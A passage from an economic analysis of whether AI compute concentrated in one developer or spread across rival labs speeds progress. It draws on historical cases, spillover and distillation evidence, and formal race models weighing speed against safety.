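*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* also describes a contest with one buyer. The Air Force might pay for several complete systems, test them, and give the production contract to the developer of the one with the best combination of performance and cost.

A single AI developer could do the same with chips. Suppose it would need 24 months to reach some level of capability with a fixed pool. It first splits the pool equally among three teams for six months, then gives all the chips to the best team. At an elasticity of 0.5, the winner makes as much progress in those six months as the whole pool would have made in 3.5. The project then takes 26.5 months, compared with almost 42 if three labs kept their chips separate throughout and shared nothing. The contest adds 2.5 months, so it saves time overall if choosing the best approach makes the remaining research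 more than 14% faster.

When teams inside a company compete for chips, the winner gets the losers' chips, whereas a lab that falls behind its competitors keeps the chips it owns or has leased. But losing is less serious for a team than for a lab, because the team's members may move to the winning project, while a lab's customers and investors can leave.

Until 2023, Google's Brain and DeepMind labs were in something like a contest, since both developed language models. No one had set rules for it, and the winner would not have received all of the other lab's chips. When the labs merged that year, one large team replaced two that could check each other's work.

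### The Manhattan Project's routes to bomb material

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, pursued several approaches under one authority. A bomb needed either uranium rich in a rare form called uranium-235 or plutonium, which reactors make from ordinary uranium. In 1942 nobody knew which method would produce enough in time, so the project's scientific leaders recommended trying three ways of separating out uranium-235 (centrifuges, diffusion of a gas through porous barriers, and electromagnets) and two kinds of reactor.

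General Leslie Groves, who took command of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, could move engineers and materials between its different methods of producing bomb fuel. The project soon dropped centrifuges but went ahead with huge plants for gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation in Tennessee, and with plutonium reactors in Washington State, before it knew whether any of them would work well enough. In the end, the diffusion plants enriched uranium part of the way and the electromagnetic plant finished the job. The uranium went into the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and the plutonium went into the one dropped on Nagasaki.

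Groves could order one plant's output sent to another, while rival companies would have had to negotiate. But his project had passed over a cheap method called thermal diffusion, which the physicist Philip Abelson kept developing for the Navy. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bombs, learned of Abelson's progress and recommended the method to Groves. Groves had a plant running within months, and its slightly enriched uranium helped speed up the others. He could adopt the method because the Navy, which he did not control, had kept funding it.

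Centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium, but they needed years of further work and the project was in a hurry, so their later success doesn't show that dropping them was a mistake. The government could also expand Groves's budget, whereas a developer with a fixed supply of chips can only give chips to a second approach by taking them from the first.

### Bell Labs and the patents AT&T had to share

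Bell Labs was the research laboratory of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. In the 1950s AT&T controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities, and its subsidiary Western Electric made more than 90% of telecommunications equipment. Yet Bell Labs was probably the most innovative industrial laboratory in the world. It invented the transistor and the solar cell, and helped invent the laser. When AT&T founded the lab in 1925, it didn't know which sciences would help with telephony, so it paid for basic research in many of them.

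This is good evidence that a monopolist can make fundamental discoveries. But AT&T was an unusual monopolist because regulators let it charge enough to earn a set return on its investments, which gave it a dependable income to spend on research. AT&T also left many inventions unused. A federal investigation in the 1930s found that it used only 4,225 of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied against a breakup. The government and AT&T settled in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-approved agreement. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly but had to license 7,820 existing patents without charge and stay out of other industries. Before then, most companies had paid 1–6% of their sales to use the patents.

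*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) used this decree to measure how much AT&T's control of its patents had held back other inventors. The researchers counted how often later patents cited Bell's, because an inventor who built on a Bell patent still had to cite it. They then compared Bell's patents with others from the same year and technology class that had previously been cited as often. The paper's 2017 version matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others. The two groups received citations at about the same rate until 1954, and Bell's began to receive more in 1955, after AT&T had offered to license its patents.

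In the first five years, other companies' citations of Bell patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32% among startups and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, established companies. Bell's own work building on these patents declined, but by less than other companies' work grew.

Watzinger and his co-authors found no increase in telecommunications. AT&T's telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor with free access to Bell's inventions still had almost no one to sell to. In other industries, inventors could use the same patents without AT&T's cooperation.

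A single AI developer's control of chips could have the same effect as AT&T's control of the telephone network. Even if the developer published every training method it discovered, outsiders would lack the chips to use those methods on a large model. The decree is weaker evidence on whether rivals would have made Bell's discoveries sooner, because it opened up one laboratory's research without creating several laboratories of comparable size. Patent citations are also only a rough measure of technical progress.

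### What one organisation can and cannot copy from a market

A single developer can get some of the benefits of a market by trying several approaches at once and having its teams compete. It can also avoid some of the waste, because it sees all the results and can move chips from failed approaches to successful ones. It is harder for a single developer than for a market to give people somewhere else to take a rejected idea.

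William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left Bell Labs and founded a semiconductor company with support from Beckman Instruments. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, traced the growth of Silicon Valley partly to Shockley's move and partly to the licensing that followed the antitrust suit. Former Google researchers have also found backers. Goldie's company raised $335 million and obtained about as much compute as Google had offered her to stay, she told the Los Angeles Times. If one developer had controlled every chip, her investors could still have given her money, but she would have had to ask that developer for compute.

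Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop in 2026 with three other leading Google researchers to automate work on important problems in science and engineering. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a founding investor and that Google Cloud supplies computing power. A single developer could support former employees in the same way, but it could also veto any project that needed its chips. Discovery Loop, by contrast, also has money from Radical Ventures, an outside investment firm that helps its startups find chips.

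A developer would struggle to promise its researchers a secure compute budget. Dai says he prefers a startup partly because he keeps the compute he has paid for, whereas Google paused projects in 2024 when it needed the chips. The developer could guarantee each team's compute in its internal rules, but the managers who wrote those rules could suspend them if a large training run fell behind schedule.

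The advantage of parallel bets also depends on who chooses them. Suppose the four ideas in the earlier example all rest on the same belief, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each idea has a 60% chance of working, and if it is wrong, none of them works. Each idea still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 76% to 49%. A research director who favours ideas that fit one theory can create this problem without noticing. Giving separate directors their own budgets would help, as long as the same executive does not appoint directors who think alike.

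Competing labs do not always think independently either. When Dai tried his board-game question on models from Google's rivals, they failed too. He says all the top labs are trying to build the best coding model because none wants to be second to reach AGI. If rivals follow the same strategy, having three labs instead of one may add little variety in approach.

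## How labs duplicate and copy each other's research

Labs that follow the same strategy will often run the same experiments unless they learn each other's results, and each lab has commercial reasons to keep its own secret.

### What secrecy makes rivals repeat

Suppose there are 20 plausible ways to improve a training method, only two of them work, and testing each takes 1,000 chips for a month. A single developer would use 20,000 chip-months to test them all, and three labs working in secret would use 60,000 between them. If one lab published its two successes, the others could adopt them immediately. But they would not know that the other 18 ideas fail, and might use up to 36,000 chip-months testing them.

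*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), a study of competition among scientists, cites earlier work by Akcigit and Liu on researchers who don't disclose their dead ends. AI labs have an extra reason not to report failures, because a rival that repeats a failed experiment has fewer chips available for other work.

Labs that follow the leaders still run many experiments of their own. MiniMax and Z.ai can study models that American labs have already released, yet they spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes this as a sign that followers cannot avoid the cost of experiments by copying. Some of those experiments presumably test new ideas, so not all of the spending is duplication. Repeating research can also be useful, as when DeepMind's experiments corrected OpenAI's advice on how large to make a model.

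### The spillover formula

A spillover is knowledge that one developer produces and another uses without paying for it. Let s be the fraction of rivals' research that a lab can use and has not already done itself. If n labs each hold K/n of the compute pool and devote a share x to research, each lab does xK/n of research itself and gains s times that amount from each of its n − 1 rivals. Its effective research compute is

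(xK/n) × (1 + (n − 1)s).

A single developer has its own research share times K. The rivals therefore match it when their research share is

n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

times as large as the single developer's. For three labs, this gives:

| Spillover s | Research share needed to match the single developer | Pace if the research shares are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times as large | 58% |
| 0.25 | 2 times | 71% |
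| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 82% |
| 0.75 | 1.2 times | 91% |
| 1 | Equal | 100% |

The middle column holds for any research elasticity, while the last column assumes an elasticity of 0.5. If the single developer devoted 62% of its compute to research, Anthropic's estimated share, three rivals with s = 0.5 would each need to devote 93% to match it. If s were below about 0.43, they could not match it even by devoting all their compute to research.

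Secrecy and overlap both reduce s, the share of rivals' discoveries that add to what a lab already knows. If a lab can learn 60% of what its rivals discover, but half of that repeats its own work, s is 0.3. If labs published everything but ran identical experiments, s would be zero. With three or more labs, s also falls if a lab's rivals duplicate each other, because the same result is useful only once.

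Delay has a similar effect. Suppose a lab learns everything its rivals discover, with no overlap, but six months late. If every lab's research compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the research that reaches the lab today used 62% as much compute as its rivals are using now. The lab gains about as much as it would from an s of 0.62 without delay. With a one-year delay, the equivalent s would be 0.38.

### Papers, open models and staff moves

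Reading papers is the easiest way to learn from a competitor. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-3 on it. Labs now seldom publish their most valuable methods, but Epoch AI notes that even the largest still follow the academic literature.

Some developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. They often publish a paper on how they built the model, as DeepSeek did. Anyone who downloads the model can see its design, but not the experiments that failed during development. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-weight models often match the capabilities of proprietary ones in less than a year.

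How close competing models seem depends on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues show that on any test with a maximum score, models trained on a fixed budget eventually catch up with models trained on a growing one, since both approach the maximum. A model that scores 98% and one that scores 94% look nearly equal, but the weaker one makes three times as many mistakes. On an open-ended measure, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap may never close.

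Developers can also stop releasing their models openly. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open AI in an essay. By April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed at first and offer open versions "eventually". China's Baidu moved in the opposite direction, releasing its ERNIE 4.5 model openly and citing DeepSeek as a reason.

Researchers who change jobs can bring unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. They move from OpenAI to smaller labs such as France's Mistral AI, and from smaller labs and universities to the leading labs. The leading labs can usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

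How much these moves speed up the frontier depends on their direction. When a follower hires from the leader, it catches up, but the frontier advances faster only if the follower then overtakes the leader or discovers something the leader can use. When the leader hires from a follower, this can speed up the frontier directly. Most evidence on copying in AI concerns followers, so it may be of little use for judging the speed of the leading lab.

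### How quickly reasoning models spread

A lab can learn from a rival's product even if the rival explains nothing. Once the lab knows that an approach works, it can put more researchers on the problem.

Reasoning models are the best-known recent example. These models work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, a skill they learn largely through reinforcement learning. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and several other labs followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and its self-described speculative guess for o1 is ten times as many. It also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

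OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true delays were longer. A lab that needed only two weeks to respond may already have been working on something similar, in which case the two labs had duplicated each other's research and the follower learned little from the announcement. DeepSeek may have had more direct help, since American security agencies accuse it of extracting reasoning from American models to train R1. Rapid spread is therefore compatible with either a high or a low s.

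An earlier case in biology shows more clearly what outsiders can work out for themselves. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its unveiling, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the general outline of DeepMind's design. DeepMind didn't publish its full method until the day the team's paper came out. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. The team trained it on 64 Nvidia chips for four weeks, which Epoch AI estimates was about half the computation DeepMind used.

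After working out a method, a follower still has to train a new model with it. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve.

### What distillation can transfer

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a trailing lab copy some of that model's abilities without knowing how its developer produced them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

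Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone could have collected 100 billion tokens this way, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. It used Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5 models, with these results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
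| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's mathematical ability but lost more than half of its science score. Estimates of the compute that distillation saves also vary widely. The largest comes from *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, a 2026 paper, which reports that distilling a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 622 chip-hours, compared with an estimated 1.2 million to train one from scratch. The 622 hours do not include training the stronger model.

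Epoch AI expects a much smaller saving for a broad range of abilities, perhaps several-fold. Olmo 3, an open model, matched or beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only part of the method, so Epoch AI treats that reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. People preferred GPT-5 to its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, only about 56% of the time. But mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge, and developers may tune distilled models to do well on particular tests.

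Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can close part of the gap by distillation, but probably not all of it. It thinks copying methods gives such a lab less of an advantage, because the leaders can copy too.

Distillation also works less well for long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that a model trained to imitate another learns the other model's answers but not how to recover from mistakes. In a task with hundreds of steps, one early error can put the imitating model in a situation its training data never covered. Reinforcement learning can teach it to recover, but then the lab copying the model has to build its own practice environments and use its own chips.

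Leading labs have also made copying harder. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99%. The measures mainly restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. DeepSeek and Moonshot then reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* stresses that this account rests largely on anonymous sources and that no public technical evidence confirms it. If the account is accurate, one lab's defences may do little to stop followers while another lab sells a comparable model with weaker protection, a problem that a single developer with no rivals would not face.

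People close to the industry disagree about how much Chinese labs owe to distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of six companies' development strategy and says it significantly shortens their development times. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer because American officials are considering sanctions.

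Distillation does not advance the frontier by itself, but it can help indirectly by saving followers compute that they can then spend on original research. But researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who used about 5,000 of o1's answers to help train a Qwen model, warned that developers who relied too much on distillation might stop innovating and come to depend on others' breakthroughs.

### The "secret sauce" study

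If labs learned everything from each other at once, they would all get similar results from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how far they do. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. They then fitted the equation

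log-odds of the score = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

The log-odds of a score is the logarithm of the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. The period term represents improvement that all developers share, the developer term represents a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder covers everything specific to one model.

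Mertens and colleagues convert each term into an equivalent amount of compute. They estimate b at 0.789, which means that ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds. Models from the last period, mid-2024 to early 2025, gained 0.692 over those from the first period, which ended in September 2023. The gain is worth

10^(0.692/0.789) = 7.5

times as much compute. Shared progress therefore made training 7.5 times as efficient over the study's period.

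Developers differed by even more. Microsoft, the most efficient, used compute 60.5 times as efficiently as the small developers that served as the baseline. DeepSeek's advantage over the same group was 2.3-fold, which made Microsoft about 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same developer, with the study finding a 41-fold difference between those near the top and bottom of the range after adjusting for release date.

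At the frontier, these advantages mattered much less than scale. The compute behind the best model grew almost 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. Better methods mostly helped developers build small models that could do what only large ones had done. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to that drop.

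The study does not measure s, so the equal split does not show that s is about 0.5. Its shared progress includes every improvement that developers made at about the same time, whether they copied it or discovered it separately. If three labs each found the same method in secret, the period term would rise even though none had learned it from another. The developer term also includes the use of stronger models as teachers, so some of a company's "secret sauce" may come from a rival.

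The large differences suggest that useful knowledge stayed inside some companies, which would put s below 1. But they could also reflect better data, or models designed to do well on this kind of test. The estimates are least certain for the labs that matter most here. For OpenAI, the standard error is almost as large as the estimated advantage, so the company could have been less efficient than the small developers or hundreds of times more efficient. Anthropic's and xAI's estimates are similarly imprecise. The compute figures for some large proprietary models are guesses by outsiders. The study also leaves out reasoning models, whose methods seem to have spread unusually fast.

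### The reward for being first

Copying spreads a discovery to more labs but reduces what the discoverer can earn from it. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion developing a method that brings in $1 billion a month until rivals match it. With a 12-month lead, the lab makes a $6 billion profit. If rivals can copy the method in four months, the lab loses $2 billion, so it has no financial reason to develop the method.

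In *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) model this conflict with two firms. A leader sells access to its model at a fixed price per token. A competitor buys some of those tokens as training data and then sets a price for its own model. Each additional token improves the copy by less than the one before, and the copy never equals the original. This distillation can reduce the leader's profit, while users can gain from having a better alternative. Large enough penalties would stop distillation, but without competition the leader could then charge monopoly prices.

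Sen and colleagues also consider how the leader could respond without relying on penalties, by distilling its own model and selling a cheaper version, which leaves less of the market for the copier. But their analysis treats the quality of the leader's best model as fixed, so it cannot show whether copying would lead the leader to do less research.

Copying spreads knowledge but can weaken labs' incentive to do research. Under the spillover formula, copying multiplies each lab's effective research by 1 + (n − 1)s, so with three labs, raising s from 0 to 0.5 doubles effective research. The frontier would then slow down only if copying also made the labs cut their research share by more than half, for example from 62% to below 31%.

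Labs might not cut research at all. Copying keeps competitors close together, and Aghion and Bloom explain their British patent data by arguing that closely matched firms have the most to gain from pulling ahead. A leader can also respond to copying by keeping its best model for internal use, which protects its lead without reducing its research. Followers would then have less to copy, and customers would have to wait for the better model.

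### Measured spillovers in other industries

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured how a firm can learn from research by companies with similar technology but lose customers when a competitor does more research. To distinguish these effects, they compared American firms by the kinds of technology they patented and, separately, by the markets they sold in. Changes in tax credits for research helped them test whether the research caused the effects. They found that the learning effect was much larger, and that society's return on research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

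Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and the sample from 705 firms to 1,985. They estimated that the return on additional research was 58% for society and 14% for the firm doing it. A single AI developer would capture more of the benefit to society than three rivals would, because a discovery by one of its teams would help all the others, but it would not capture the gains to companies outside AI.

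AI labs use similar technology and compete in similar markets, so they both benefit from and are harmed by each other's research. In their main estimates, Lucking and colleagues found that a 10% rise in research by technologically similar firms was associated with a rise of about 3% in a firm's market value, while a 10% rise in research by competitors was associated with a fall of about 0.9%. When they used only the variation in research caused by tax credits, the gain shrank to about 1% and the loss stayed about the same. By those estimates, the gain and loss nearly cancel for a firm whose technological neighbours are also its competitors.

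Firms did not appear to cut their own research when other firms did more. When technologically similar firms increased their research by 10%, a firm's research spending relative to its sales rose by about 1.25%. A 10% increase by competitors was associated with a rise of about 0.5%. This is some evidence against the fear that copying destroys the incentive to innovate. But many of these firms could protect their inventions with patents, whereas AI labs rely heavily on secrecy, which no longer protects a method once a rival learns it.

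These results cannot supply a value for s because they describe how a firm responds to the combined research of many other companies, and AI has only a few leading labs. Epoch AI also doubts that spillovers of this size could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### Races to solve protein structures

Fear of losing a race can make researchers hurry. Hill and Stein studied this in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules such as proteins. The field suits the question because its shared archive of results, the Protein Data Bank, records when teams worked on the same structure and scores the quality of each result.

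Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure looked in advance by using what scientists already knew about the protein to predict how often later papers would cite the structure. Teams working on structures near the top of this scale were 60% more likely to be in a race than teams working on structures near the bottom. They also finished more than two months sooner, but their results were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

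Hill and Stein tested whether promising protein structures were of lower quality because they were harder to solve. They looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to cover a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among these groups, which suggests that competition caused much of it. In a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, those told that a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

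Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, usually by running an entirely new experiment. Racing brought an initial answer sooner, but Hill and Stein put the cost of this repeated work at $2.3–6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, based on about $120,000 for a typical structure.

The race had this effect even though the winner did not take everything. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, although winners received more attention. An AI lab that releases a model a few months after a rival can still find customers, so the loss from coming second may be moderate in AI too.

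An AI lab in a hurry might skip experiments that would show which part of a new method worked, then need to run them before building its next model. If the lab's supply of chips is fixed, this would delay its other research. But labs replace their models often, so a flaw in one release may harm them less than a flawed molecular structure harms biologists, who may rely on it for years.

Structural biologists have to disclose their results to get credit for being first. Since 1999, most journals have required them to deposit their data when they publish, so a faster race makes the knowledge available to everyone sooner. An AI lab, by contrast, can win customers with a better model while keeping its training method secret, so its rivals may have to repeat the same experiments.

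## How rivalry shifts chips between research, customers and safety

A lab that wants to overtake its rivals can rush its experiments or give research more of its chips. If it cannot get more chips, it has to take them from safety work or customers.

### Speed and safety in a fixed pool

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models what happens when more firms share a fixed pool of resources while competing to build AGI first. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AGI could be disastrous for everyone. In the model, as the number of firms grows,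 more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a developer's chance of reaching AGI equals the percentage of the whole pool it devotes to speed, and the chance that AGI is safe equals the percentage all developers together devote to safety. Suppose also that unsafe AGI is worth nothing to anyone. A single developer does best by splitting the pool evenly. Moving one percentage point from safety to speed would raise its chance of reaching AGI from 50% to 51% but lower the chance of safety from 50% to 49%, so it would gain nothing.

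If three firms share the pool equally and start with the same even split, each has about 17% of the pool on speed. If one of them moves a percentage point of the pool from safety to speed, its chance of winning rises by 6%, from about 17% to 18%, while the chance of safety falls by only 2%, as before. The firm therefore makes the move, and so do its rivals, until 75% of the pool is on speed and 25% on safety. With n firms, the share on speed is n/(n + 1).

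Whether AGI arrives sooner also depends on economies of scale and copying, neither of which the paper's abstract mentions. In the simplified version, the firms' chances add up, so three firms have a 75% chance of reaching AGI, compared with 50% for the single developer. But suppose each firm has to complete every step of the research itself. Each puts 25% of the chip pool into speed, half as much as the single developer. With a research elasticity of 0.5, it works at 71% of the single developer's pace, even though it has taken chips from safety. The three firms would overtake the single developer only if each could use more than half of its rivals' research.

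Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can spend more on both speed and safety.

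### Three racing labs and a common rule

Gan's model of prizes and shared risk gives timings for a similar conflict. In his scenario, three racing labs would take 18 months. They would take 69 months if a single rule, designed to maximise their combined payoff, set the same research share for all three.

The difference arises because a lab that arrives a month later loses 0.25% of the value of its stake by waiting for its profits, and another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the commercial prize. The delay gives safety research more time, but a lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the risk that all three labs could remove together. It therefore slows down only if a month's delay by all three would raise the chance of survival by about three times its own loss, or 8.3%, for example from 50% to 54%. Gan attributes 0.25 percentage points of this threshold to the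 wait for profits, 0.50 to the shared risk and 7.5 to the prize.

When all labs follow the same rule, none falls behind by waiting, and every lab's delay counts. An improvement of 0.25%, from 50% to 50.1%, is then enough to justify another month of waiting.

| Case | Compute used for research | Months needed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
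| Labs compete for the prize, but each counts all the risk from its own research | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The 37-month figure follows from Gan's arrival-time formula. Removing either the prize or the shared-risk problem slows the labs a great deal, because each makes the other worse. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Because of this interaction, the prize accounts for 91% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if Gan removes it first, but 39% if he removes it after the shared-risk problem.

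The 18 months are an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe, from an example by the AI Futures Project, which writes AI scenarios. He also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, and he set how strongly the prize rewards speed to make that their best choice. A one-year lead then multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The race would take 29 months if the prize rewarded speed half as strongly, and 14.6 months if it rewarded speed twice as strongly.

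The 69-month estimate is no more certain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the best common rule would put 0.72% of compute into research, which implies about 48 months. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so after 69 months each lab would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start. Labs that had nearly stopped developing better models would probably buy fewer chips than this assumes, which would delay them further.

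Full openness would also end the race in this model. If every lab published its findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. One lab's research would then bring forward the benefits and the danger for everyone in the same proportion, so each lab would make the same trade-off as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

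Openness could also speed up research, an effect Gan leaves out. He measures shared research by the labs' average effort, so three labs that publish everything advance no faster than one of them would alone at the same research share. Under the spillover formula, however, three labs that learned everything from each other and duplicated no work would each have three times as much effective research. Openness could therefore weaken the labs' wish to race while enabling them to advance faster.

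### Why a merger differs from a common rule

A common rule limits the share of compute each lab gives to research but leaves the chips split among three companies, whereas a merger combines them. If the merged developer kept the research share at 50%, it would finish in about 12.5 months. If it instead took 18 months, like the racing labs, it would need only 17% of its chips for research, leaving 83% for customers and safety.

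How a merged developer would use its chips depends on its aims. In Gan's model, the payoff depends on the arrival date and the risk, and both depend on the amount of compute used for research. A merged developer with the same payoff as the common rule would therefore also take 69 months, using 0.02% of its chips for research instead of 0.06%. Pooling makes faster progress possible, but a developer that fears catastrophe and has no rivals may not want to go faster.

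Gan also varies the number of labs, but each lab that joins the race brings its own chips. The right-hand column below uses his formula to divide a fixed pool instead, equal to the three labs' combined compute:

| Number of labs | Months if each brings its own chips | Months if they divide a fixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69 |
| 2 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 16.1 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 17.3 |

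Two labs compete less intensely than three and have spare chips, so a fixed supply does not slow them down. Four labs want to use all their chips for research except the 5% that Gan reserves for safety. Adding a fifth lab or more cannot raise the share that goes to research, and it leaves each lab with fewer chips. The frontier therefore advances fastest with four labs, and slightly more slowly with six than with three. The exact number that gives the fastest progress depends on Gan's assumed inputs, and copying would raise it.

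### When rivals hold back

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models how tightly developers choose to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. In the model, a single developer is the most careful, two rivals can be the most reckless, and further rivals reduce the recklessness.

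With N equal players, the gain from being slightly stronger is proportional to (N − 1)/N². That is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, because a small improvement is less likely to change who wins in a crowded field. Each player's expected prize also shrinks as the field grows, so each has less to lose, but a catastrophe remains just as bad. If players fear catastrophe much more than they value winning, the smaller gain matters more than the smaller prize, and they become more careful.

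Polborn and Gan reach different results largely because they make different assumptions about who causes the danger. In Polborn's model, the least careful player alone determines the risk, so a player that takes more risk than the others causes all of the increase. In Gan's main case, each lab contributes an equal part of the total risk, and that part shrinks as labs join. When Gan instead gives each lab a fixed amount of risk, the pressure from the prize peaks at three labs and then declines. Polborn's players also don't compete for chips, so his result about how much risk they accept is little evidence of how dividing a fixed supply changes the pace of progress.

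*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a catastrophe becomes possible once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. Progress raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader eventually pauses until safety or its rival catches up, while a firm that is behind keeps going. At moderate risk, the firms may race or pause, depending on what each expects of the other. Pausing becomes harder to sustain if a firm can hide its latest capabilities, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

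*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), compares two firms with a monopolist. Each firm advances at the same fixed speed until it stops for good. The two firms always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, because a rival's progress gives a firm at least as much reason to continue. Because the speed is fixed, the result cannot show whether rivals would get there sooner. There is a limit to how far competition takes the technology if each firm sees at once when the other stops, but if they find out slowly enough, they may never stop.

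Labs that discover they are nearly level with a rival may cut corners on safety to win, according to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This harm outweighs the benefits of openness only when a small lead nearly decides the race.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, though Amodei thought it would be hard to enforce. In September, six companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts it will not slow the race.

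One lab's restraint would also achieve little in that model. If one of the three cut its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the other two would cut theirs only to 35%. They would finish in about 20 months instead of 18, according to the arrival-time formula.

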